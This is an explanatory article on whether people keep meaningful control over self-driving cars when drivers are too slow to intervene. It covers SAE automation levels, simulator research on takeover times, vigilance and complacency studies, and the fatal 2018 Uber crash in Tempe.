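# Human control over self-driving cars when the driver is too slow to intervene

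## Driving automation and the demand for human control

In a self-driving car, a computer system does some or all of the driving. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, and more capable versions also monitor the road and select a response. Many new cars do some of this while a driver supervises, and in several cities companies such as Waymo run taxis with nobody at the wheel. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum requires such a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. It also amended about 90 older regulations to cover vehicles with automated driving systems, including those without traditional driver controls. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers still disagree about what human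 control of such a car requires and whether anyone has it.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 kilometres per hour while the woman in the driver's seat reads a message on her phone. Past a bend, 150 metres ahead, a van has stopped across the lane. The car covers 33 metres every second and needs about 70 metres to stop on a dry road (assuming a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared), so braking has to begin within roughly 2.4 seconds. If the car's system detects the van, it brakes, and the woman may notice only a jolt. If it does not, she has to look up, see the van, realise that the car is not slowing and press the brake in that time.

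Whether that was ever her job depends on the kind of automation in the car.

### Who must notice and who must respond

*J3016* (2021), a reference document from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, sets out the usual scale for driving automation, with six levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for human control, and they can be told apart by who must notice when something goes wrong and who must respond.

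| Kind of automation | Who must notice | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation (Level 2) | The driver | The driver |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | The system, which alerts the person; the person must also notice obvious vehicle faults, such as a burst tyre | The person |
| Driverless operation (Level 4) | The system | The system |

Under partial automation, the car steers and adjusts its speed, but its system recognises only some of the objects and events on the road. The driver has to watch for the rest and may not be warned about them. If the car on the motorway is partially automated, the woman was responsible for noticing the van and should not have been looking at her phone.

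Under conditional automation, the system does all of the driving, but only within its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a system for low-speed traffic on motorways in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. When the car is about to leave this domain, or the system detects a fault in itself, it issues a *takeover request*, a signal that the driver must resume driving. (SAE International's own term is "request to intervene".) Until then, the driver may read her phone. She must be receptive to an alert but need not monitor the driving, just as a person can hear a fire alarm without having watched it. After the request, the system continues driving for "at least several seconds". SAE International gives no more exact figure.

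A system of this kind has to handle sudden hazards within its domain, including the stopped van. But it can request a takeover only if it detects that it is in difficulty. If it misreads the van as open road, nothing triggers a request, and because the woman has no duty to watch the road, nobody is responsible for catching the error. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, cite a 2016 crash in which a driver died after the car's automation mistook a large white truck for part of the sky.

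At Level 4 the system must also provide its own fallback. If it fails or reaches the edge of its domain, it carries out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings the vehicle to a stable stop to lower the risk of a crash. The manoeuvre can be as simple as stopping in the lane. SAE International describes a more elaborate example, in which a driverless vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, pulls on to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Some conditional systems can do the same when there is a clear shoulder beside the road, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot do it every time.

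A Level 4 car may still have somebody in the driver's seat, but that person is a passenger and can be asleep. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, distinguishes trips on which a person will need to drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety", which fits conditional automation, from trips on which the person will need to drive only to reach the destination. The second kind of prompt occurs, for example, when a Level 4 motorway system comes to the end of the motorway. If the person sleeps through it, the car parks itself.

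The levels also differ in what happens when a person tries to *override* the automation, meaning to cancel or replace what it is doing at that moment. Level 2 and 3 systems hand over control immediately. A Level 4 system may delay, for instance in the middle of a tight curve or in a convoy too closely spaced for a human to drive in safely. SAE International also allows for designs that refuse the override altogether to reduce the risk of a crash. Such designs raise a difficulty for the view that the override is the core of human control, because engineers withhold it for the sake of safety.

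Manufacturers assign a level number to describe their design intent, and no set of tests can conclusively establish it. Under SAE International's scheme, a Level 3 system still relies on the person behind the wheel to take over, even if that person has nodded off. The level therefore identifies who has a duty to respond but is no evidence that the person can. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, made a similar point about the new UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It urged regulators not to underestimate what they ask of people who supervise these systems, and not to shift responsibility to the user while an automated system is driving.

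### Which parts of driving the system takes over

"Driving" covers several activities, and automation does not take them over all at once. In 1985 the traffic psychologist John Michon divided the driver's task into three levels, each of which sets limits for the one below it:

- **Strategic:** planning the trip. The woman decides to visit her sister tonight and to take the motorway.
- **Tactical:** manoeuvring in traffic. She decides to overtake a lorry, or to slow down in rain.
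- **Operational:** the moment-to-moment handling of the car. She corrects the steering in a gust of wind, or stamps on the brake.

ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the technical equivalent of *J3016*, uses this division to define the "dynamic driving task", which includes everything operational and tactical but excludes the strategic part. Steering and changing speed are operational, while planning a manoeuvre, signalling and sounding the horn are tactical. Watching for objects and responding to them counts as both.

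Partial automation takes over the operational level and a limited share of the watching. The driver keeps the tactical and strategic levels and most of the watching. This split is odd in the case of the stopped van, because the driver has to notice the van while she is no longer steering or braking, and then resume control with little time to react.

Conditional automation and driverless operation take over both the operational and tactical levels. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that, under the UN's draft rules of January 2026, an active system likewise performs all the tactical and operational functions of driving. People keep only the strategic level, and only part of it in a fleet of driverless taxis or delivery vans, where software may set the times, plan the routes and sometimes pick the destinations,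 in line with purposes set by a human dispatcher.

The woman on the motorway is in control at the strategic level. The car is on that road, heading for that town, because she wanted to see her sister. But when the van appears, the system decides whether to brake or swerve and how hard, because she handed those decisions over when she switched it on. This ambiguity is one reason SAE International strongly discourages loose talk of who "has control" of a car. The word has too many technical, legal and everyday meanings, and saying that the driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that all human authority has gone. SAE advises anyone who uses the word to spell out first which goals, inputs and outputs a human determines and how much authority the computer has over the rest.

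### The phrase "meaningful human control"

The best-known attempt to say what kind of human control matters grew out of a debate in the 2010s among diplomats, campaigners and scholars about autonomous weapons. Once launched, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, describe the main objections. Some critics doubted that robots could draw the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as the one between combatants and civilians. Others thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a human being lives, however good the machine might be. A third objection was that if such a weapon killed civilians by mistake, there might be no person whom anyone could fairly hold responsible, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*.

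Campaigners summed up these concerns in the principle that people, not computers and their algorithms, should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven credit this principle to the organisation Article 36. The accepted phrase for it became "meaningful human control". Earlier formulas required a human "in the loop" but were vague about what that human would be able to do. The word "meaningful" shifted the emphasis to the quality of the control.

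The demand is for "meaningful" human control because a soldier can sit at a weapon's console, take part in every firing and still control nothing of importance. Horowitz and Scharre, two researchers on military technology, gave the example in 2015 of a person whose whole task is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The weapon may be unable to fire without that person, but the person has neither the information nor the options to decide differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that even people with real causal influence over a system may lack meaningful control if they cannot respond appropriately in the circumstances or have a false idea of what the system can do. They add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a government that names somebody as the responsible person without securing these treats that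 person unfairly and may find that the charge does not hold up in court.

All of this applies to drivers with little change. A driver who looks up because a chime has sounded, and brakes because that is what the chime means, has done much the same as the person with the button. One difference is that the driver can see the road. Given enough time, she can see the van, judge whether the next lane is free and choose between braking and steering round it, so her presence matters. But her presence may make no difference to what happens if she has too little time, even though she is still in the loop.

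Policy-makers and designers had agreed on the slogan without a detailed theory of what it required of a weapon, let alone of a car.

### The puzzle

The difficulty for self-driving cars fits into a short argument:

1. A person controls a car only if that person can intervene in each of its consequential decisions.
2. In some urgent moments, nobody can intervene in time.
3. So in those moments the car is under nobody's control.

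Ordinary driving supports the first premise, the *direct-control view*. A driver can brake or turn the wheel at any moment, and most people would say that is why she is in control. The second premise is a factual claim, which experimenters can test by measuring how quickly people resume driving after their attention has been elsewhere. It covers everyone who might step in, not only the person on board. The engineer who wrote the software did so months earlier. Some driverless fleets have remote assistants, but they give advice and do not drive. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops in front of an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This works because the car has already stopped, and it would not help a car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour with a van 150 metres ahead.

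For conditional automation, the conclusion applies only to occasional periods of a few seconds. For a driverless car without a steering wheel or pedals, it seems to apply to the whole trip, since a passenger may be able to do no more than demand a stop. If the argument is sound, regulators are allowing heavy machines on public roads with nobody controlling them at times, and it is hard to see who should answer for the harm these machines do.

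There are two ways to resolve this. One is to keep the first premise and restrict the cars so that the second is never true on a public road. Lawmakers could allow automation only at speeds, and with warnings, that leave a person time to act. They could also require drivers to keep their eyes on the road and prohibit vehicles that have no driver controls. These restrictions would give up whatever safety driverless cars might bring and the mobility they offer to people who cannot drive.

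The other option is to revise the first premise, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do. They hold that people can have meaningful control over a system without a say in each decision, provided that the system responds to the right human reasons and that some person understands it and can answer for what it does. Those who follow them need an account of control that is not too easy to satisfy. The woman on the motorway chose her destination, and the car was taking her there when it met the van, but no critic of autonomous weapons would have accepted such a weak connection as human control.

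## How long drivers need to take back control

Experimenters have tested the second premise, that in some urgent moments nobody can intervene in time, mostly by timing volunteers in driving simulators. In these experiments, *takeover time* runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first real steering, braking or other control action. The *time budget* runs from the request to the moment the car would reach the hazard or its own limit. A driver whose takeover time exceeds the time budget is too late to intervene, and even one who acts within it may still crash because braking also takes time.

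### From the alert to the first movement

Suppose the woman on the motorway is in a conditionally automated car, and the system issues a takeover request because roadworks have closed her lane ahead. She has to notice the chime, look up from her phone, put it down, and bring her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. She also has to see what is happening on the road, work out what it means for her, and choose whether to brake or change lanes. After she acts, she keeps correcting her steering and speed for some time. The steps overlap, so her hands may reach the wheel while she is still looking for the reason for the chime.

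It is unclear which step in taking back control takes longest. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms to the controls than to perceive and process the alert. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* (Wintersberger, Green and Riener) cites another team who attributed takeover time mainly to thinking. The answer probably depends on what the driver was doing. Wintersberger and colleagues expect movement to matter more as automation improves, because people will then eat, play games or turn their seats round.

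Most researchers measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which they commonly define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, prefer this to the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. They cite experiments in which drivers got physically ready in about the same time whatever the situation, which suggests that getting ready is largely a reflex.

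Understanding the road, which psychologists call *situation awareness*, takes longer and varies more. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) gives the usual definition, which is perceiving what is around the car, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The woman might see a row of cones ahead and a motorcycle in her mirror. She also has to understand that the cones close her lane and that the motorcycle is about to overtake. If she anticipates where the motorcycle will be in three seconds, she will wait before moving over. But she can turn the wheel as soon as she has seen the cones, before she has worked out what the motorcycle will do.

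A driver who has her hands on the wheel is not necessarily ready to drive. Wintersberger and colleagues call a handover "sufficient" once the driver is physically able to steer and control the speed, and "full" only when she has complete situation awareness. They say most experimenters stop timing at the sufficient handover. In an earlier study that Gruden and colleagues describe, some drivers had taken over by the usual definition because they pressed the brake, but they could then do nothing further to avoid the collision.

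### Average takeover times

Zhang and colleagues carried out the largest meta-analysis of these experiments. They searched for studies until December 2018 and kept 129, with 4,556 participants. Each study had to involve partial automation or a higher level, with the driver's hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, and report an average takeover time. Most experimenters tested several conditions, so the researchers had 520 averages.

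A meta-analysis of driver takeover times compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect. It also correlated conditions with takeover times across all the experiments, and then fitted a statistical model that combined the two approaches. All three methods gave similar main results.

The mean of the 520 averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures how much the averages differed between conditions and gives little information about how much individual drivers differed. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the highest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown.

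Drivers took back control much faster in more urgent conditions. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds at high urgency, where a collision was at most 8 seconds away or the experimenters had told people to react as fast as they could. It was 3.03 seconds at medium urgency and 3.95 seconds at low urgency.

In comparisons within the same experiment, using a handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a film on a fixed screen, added only 0.29 seconds. Tasks that involved only listening or thinking had no clear effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices when they may need to take over urgently.

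Drivers who received a takeover request acted 0.58 seconds sooner than drivers who had to notice the problem for themselves. They responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual alert, although this figure comes from five or fewer studies. The likely reason is that a driver looking at a phone can miss a light on the dashboard.

The effect of other traffic is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about half a second longer when other vehicles were around, presumably because they had more to check. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task also took longer, averaging 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. But *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, reports shorter takeover times at higher traffic volumes. The two analyses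 may differ because heavy traffic can make a situation both harder to assess and more urgent.

These averages have several biases, some of which may make the times too long and others too short. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five of the 129 took place in a real car. Volunteers in a simulator cannot be hurt, so they may react more slowly than they would on a road, which would make the measured times too long. But the volunteers also knew they were in an experiment on automated driving, and most went through several trials. The second takeover was about a second faster than the first, and drivers who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster than those who could not. A commuter who has not had a takeover request for three months is more like a volunteer on the first trial, and may be even slower.

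Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. This is far below the simulator average, but it doesn't show that ordinary drivers are that fast. Manufacturers generally pay their test drivers to watch for trouble, while an ordinary driver may be looking at a phone. Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of the simulator effects more than the exact number of seconds, which seems the right way to use them.

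Averages hide the slowest drivers, which is a more serious problem for safety. Takeover times have a long tail of drivers who need much more time than the mean, and the averages exclude drivers who never reacted. Whether a crash happens depends on the slowest drivers, so Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe time budget from their data. They found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rise together (the correlation was 0.82), so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to increase the variation between drivers.

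### Drivers use the time they have

Drivers take longer to take back control when they have more time available, so the 2.72-second figure doesn't measure only their reflexes. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues could compare directly, a larger time budget added 1.35 seconds to the mean takeover time. Liang and colleagues list several experiments in which researchers varied the time budget and then suggested a suitable one.

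| Speed (km/h) | Time budgets tested (s) | Mean takeover times (s) | Budget suggested (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |
| 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 8 or more |
| 72 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 7.5 |
| 97 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 7 |
| 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 8 |
| 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 7 or more |

The pattern is clear overall, but at 72 kilometres per hour drivers were slightly faster with the longer budget, and at 97 the budget made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing how fast drivers can intervene from how fast they want to. When people have time, they check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so a longer takeover time can be a good sign. Several experimenters found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, which means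 a very short takeover time can be a bad sign.

*Over to You, Automation* (2017), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no hazard to avoid. Those with a distracting task took longer. The 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, drove at 70 miles per hour (113 kilometres per hour) in normal motorway conditions and received takeover requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds.

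The figure of 25.7 seconds is relevant to how early a car should request a planned handover, such as at the end of its motorway section. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to hurry, so the figure does not mean that a driver would need that long to brake for a stopped van. Eriksson and Stanton warn against basing planned handovers on data from emergencies. A lead time of 7 seconds could make drivers swerve or brake harshly, which may be acceptable to avoid a crash but otherwise endangers other road users. The two researchers also want designers to accommodate the whole range of drivers, not just the average one.

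### How long driving stays unstable

In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, the drivers chose when to take over, so a slow takeover could mean that the driver either had difficulty or was in no hurry. Pampel, Large and colleagues fixed the time of the handover in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*. They put 16 drivers in a simulated traffic jam at 40 miles per hour. The car gave either 5 or 50 seconds' notice before handing over control, and the driver could not take over early. Each person drove with both lengths of notice, once while playing Tetris on a tablet and once without. Just before the handover the traffic cleared, and the researchers recorded the next minute of manual driving.

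After the longer notice, drivers sped up sooner to suit the open road. They averaged 63.9 miles per hour over the minute, against 60.7 after the short notice, and the difference had shrunk by the end. Pampel and colleagues take the quicker acceleration as evidence of better situation awareness. This is plausible, but speed is an indirect measure of what a driver has understood, and the length of notice had no significant effect on how drivers scanned the road.

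Unexpectedly, drivers who had not been playing the game took up to 25 seconds to settle in their lane after 5 seconds' notice, while those who had been playing showed no such pattern. The game may have kept people alert during a dull stretch of driving. Or the drivers who were watching the road may have tried to take over early by turning the wheel, and were still turning it when control passed to them. The experiment, with 16 participants, is too small to settle the matter, but it is evidence against the idea that distraction always makes the first moments of driving worse.

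Other researchers have also found that drivers need more time to regain full control after they take over. Gruden and colleagues combined data from two moving-simulator experiments set on a city road, and found that steering and speed settled within 8 to 10 seconds, but the drivers' heart rate and skin conductance took longer to recover. Another team asked drivers to say "stable" as soon as they felt fully in charge of the car, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. Pampel and colleagues cite a study in which drivers took up to 40 seconds to stabilise.

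One study in Gruden and colleagues' survey found much longer effects, with about a quarter of drivers spending over 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane for more than five minutes after the takeover. The estimates differ so widely partly because studies define "stable" differently. A car can hold a steady line while its driver is still anxious, and a driver may feel in charge before checking all the mirrors. Even the shortest estimate is several times the average takeover time in an emergency.

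### How much warning is enough

In the most recent broad survey of time budgets, Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025 and found no single budget that suits every driver and situation. Researchers have suggested budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. Many use 7 seconds for a distracted driver, but the experimenters who first tested that figure noted that drivers still had low situation awareness. The right budget also depends on speed. One team judged 7 seconds too long at 80 kilometres per hour and about right between 100 and 130.

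Researchers disagree partly because they want different things from a handover. Those who aim to prevent collisions can accept a shorter warning than those who aim for comfort. In one study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15 because of how the handover felt. But if the request comes very early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

Liang and colleagues propose to treat the time budget as a sum:

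*time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer*

The buffer is the time after the driver's first input, while she carries out the manoeuvre and steadies the car. Calculated from the time budgets that researchers had suggested, the average buffer was 6.00 seconds and the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds. So more than two thirds of a suitable warning period comes after the driver's first input, which is when experimenters usually stop timing. The calculation is rough because it mixes studies with different aims and speeds and uses average takeover times. A slow driver would use up part of the buffer before touching the controls.

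Liang and colleagues propose a car that adapts the warning to the driver. It would estimate the driver's takeover time from posture, gaze and traffic, then add a suitable buffer. This looks sensible where the car knows well in advance that it must hand over. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the exact relationship between time budget, takeover time and outcome that such a system would need. The sensors also limit how early the car can warn the driver, so if a problem comes into view 4 seconds ahead, the time budget is 4 seconds however long the driver is predicted to need.

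Regulators have faced the same question for conditional automation. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane while the person does something else. It came into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). An amendment of January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021) raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres per hour.

According to the text on MarkLines, a car-industry information service, the driver can override such a system at any time. While active, the system must manage all situations, including failures, and must be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond properly to a request to take back control. As soon as it issues the request, the car must also switch off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens, such as a film or game. This rule does not affect a phone in the driver's hand, which is the more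 serious cause of delay.

The regulation's original text is usually quoted as requiring the car, in ordinary cases, to wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. That is longer than any of the average takeover times in the table above, and slightly longer than Liang and colleagues' average takeover time and buffer combined. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took much longer than 10 seconds, but the car remains under control when a driver is slow because the system keeps driving and then stops the car.

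A car at 130 kilometres per hour covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. A 10-second warning is possible at a known motorway exit, but seldom for a van stopped just past a bend. For sudden hazards, the regulation relies on the system to brake and steer. The regulation may soon apply to fewer cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems that regulators have already approved under the new UN rules on automated driving.

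### A hundred metres at 70 miles per hour

Consider a car whose system first detects an obstacle 100 metres ahead, cannot deal with it and at once issues a takeover request. The car is travelling at 31.3 metres per second, the speed in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. With the same braking as in the original motorway example (8 metres per second squared), the distance it needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

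31.3² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 61 metres

To stop before the obstacle, the driver must begin braking within the next 39 metres, which the car covers in about 1.2 seconds. The time budget is longer, at 3.2 seconds, because it is the time the car would take to reach the obstacle at constant speed.

The right comparison is with highly urgent takeovers, for which Zhang and colleagues found a mean time of 2.25 seconds, about a second too long. For an urgent takeover with an audible alert and a driver occupied by a visual task, their statistical model gives estimates of 1.62 seconds under partial automation, and 2.71 seconds at higher levels of automation if she is holding a device. The table shows what would happen with each of these times, assuming she brakes at full force as soon as she touches the pedal.

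| Driver | Takeover time (s) | Distance left when braking begins (m) | Speed at the obstacle (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation, visual task | 1.62 | 49 | 50 |
| Average of highly urgent conditions | 2.25 | 30 | 81 |
| Higher automation, device in hand | 2.71 | 15 | 98 |

All three drivers act within the time budget and still hit the obstacle. Real drivers rarely brake at full force immediately, so their impact speeds would probably be higher. A driver might steer around the obstacle instead, which can take less room than stopping. But to do that safely, she has to know whether the next lane is free, and situation awareness is what she is most likely to lack a second after looking up.

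These estimates may be too pessimistic for such a short warning, because people react faster when they have less time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review that found a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds when the time budget was 3 seconds. In the experiment at 60 kilometres per hour in the first table, the mean with the same budget was 2.07 seconds. If the lower figure is right, the average driver could stop about 3 metres short of the obstacle, but a driver who was 0.2 seconds slower would hit it. Averages from short time budgets are also too low, because they leave out drivers who had not reacted before impact.

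The second premise therefore holds in some situations but not every time a driver looks away, and distance makes a great difference. At 150 metres from the van, the woman in the original example had about 2.4 seconds before she had to brake. If she took over in 2.25 seconds, the average in urgent situations, she would just stop behind it. If she was holding her phone and took 2.71 seconds, she would hit it at about 45 kilometres per hour. Both takeover times come mostly from drivers who received an alert, and she would get no alert if the car misread the van.

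## Why supervising drivers lose track of the road

Partial automation relies on the driver to watch the road and notice hazards the car misses, but people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails. Their attention falls when little happens, and their trust grows with each uneventful trip. Their driving skill fades with disuse, and they sometimes misjudge which mode the car is in.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

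*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gave the classic explanation, using examples from process plants and aircraft. She argued that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. In practice, these tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

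Watching for a rare fault is dull, and few people can keep it up for long. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of what is going on, and an operator who only watches has little chance to maintain either. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The operator of an automated plant has to take over without that preparation, when something has probably gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

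Bainbridge saw a further difficulty in asking a person to check a computer's decisions. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster and considers more than a person could, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. A supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If a car's software misreads a van, the driver sees only that the car has not begun to slow, and by the time this looks wrong she may have a second left to react.

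Bainbridge concluded that the response to failures that develop within a few seconds has to be automatic. She argued that if engineers cannot make that response reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. By that reasoning, the car must be able to brake for the van by itself, even when the driver is watching the road.

### Attention falls when little happens

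People get worse at detecting targets during a monotonous task, a decline psychologists call a *vigilance decrement*. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent over 30 minutes. Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth, published in 1950, for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. This is probably too strong, because people in the other study kept most of their ability to detect targets over that time.

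Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton looked for the same decline among drivers in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Volunteers in a simulated self-driving car had to detect road hazards that its automation would miss. They detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and tended to react more slowly as the drive went on. In a second simulator study by the same group, drivers' ability to respond to such hazards fell by as much as 21 per cent after 40 minutes, F&I and Showroom's *Study* (2019) reported.

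Greenlee told Rice University (2019) that drivers must stay alert until automated systems are completely reliable, but that the research clearly shows drivers do not stay alert. He is asking drivers to do something they did badly in his own experiments.

Some evidence also comes from real roads. *Underload on the Road*, a review of ways to measure vigilance, describes an experiment in which highway drivers pressed a button attached to one finger whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly under partial automation than when driving manually, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive.

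Supervising drivers fairly consistently react more slowly over time, but the slowing ranges from slight to severe. *Mind the road* reports a simulator experiment in which neither the time spent driving nor the type of driving had a significant overall effect on how fast people responded to hazards. Responses slowed slightly over time under partial automation but stayed about the same in manual driving. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, calls the slowing of supervisors' reactions over time a "nearly universal finding". A slower button press does not translate directly into a number of crashes.

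### Trust grows with each uneventful trip

A driver whose car has handled a thousand bends without trouble has good reason to expect it to handle the next one. Her trust becomes dangerous when it exceeds what the car can do, or when she stops checking. Safety researchers call this *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a system less than the task requires, usually because the system seldom fails. Operators become more likely to miss a failure as the automation improves. Researchers have found this complacency among air traffic controllers, pilots and ships' crews.

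*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested this on a track with real cars. Across three experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car. The lead car then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid because the automation would not. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and their own car reminded them when they looked away.

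Of the 76 drivers who faced the object while supervising, 21 (28 per cent) crashed into it, even though all 21 had their eyes on it. Some never put their hands on the wheel, and requiring drivers to keep their hands there made no difference to how they responded.

Trust in the automation appears to explain part of this. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a presentation by a Volvo Cars researcher, compares trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, between the 21 drivers who crashed and the 55 who did not. Only drivers with high trust crashed, and drivers with high trust generally responded later. This doesn't prove that trust caused the crashes, since people who readily trust a machine may differ in other ways. Some drivers may also have judged a garbage bag harmless. Still, after the automation had performed well for half an hour, more than a quarter of the drivers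 sat and watched as the car drove into an object.

### Skill fades, and people mistake the mode

The evidence that supervising drivers lose skill is weaker, because Bainbridge was writing about plant operators, not drivers. She described how experienced operators change a setting with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot the target and then overcorrect. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control. So skilled operators who have only been monitoring may take over like beginners, and may be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own actions. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

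Drivers could lose skills in a similar way. A woman who uses automation only on motorways still steers and brakes in town every day, so she may lose little. But she gets less practice at steering round an obstacle at 120 kilometres per hour, which she would need to do to avoid the van. Someone who learned to drive in a highly automated car might never have developed that skill.

*Mode confusion* is a simpler error, in which the driver believes the automation is on when it is off, or that it is doing more than it is. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes the crash of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a partial automation system, for years. He told reporters in August 2026 that he had wrongly assumed the system was engaged and had bent down to pick up his phone. With nobody driving, the car veered into the oncoming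 lane, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion. Shanahan added that he used to have no worries at 20 miles per hour on "autopilot", which suggests that trust had made him less likely to check the mode, though this is only one man's account.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, which did all of the driving on a mapped route. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and intervene in an emergency, so her task was much like that of a driver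 under partial automation.

The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (72 kilometres per hour) on a dry road lit by street lamps. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and vehicle | Looking down |
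| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for 1 second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel to the left |

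The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour). Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system had more than 5 seconds of data on Herzberg but could not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do so.

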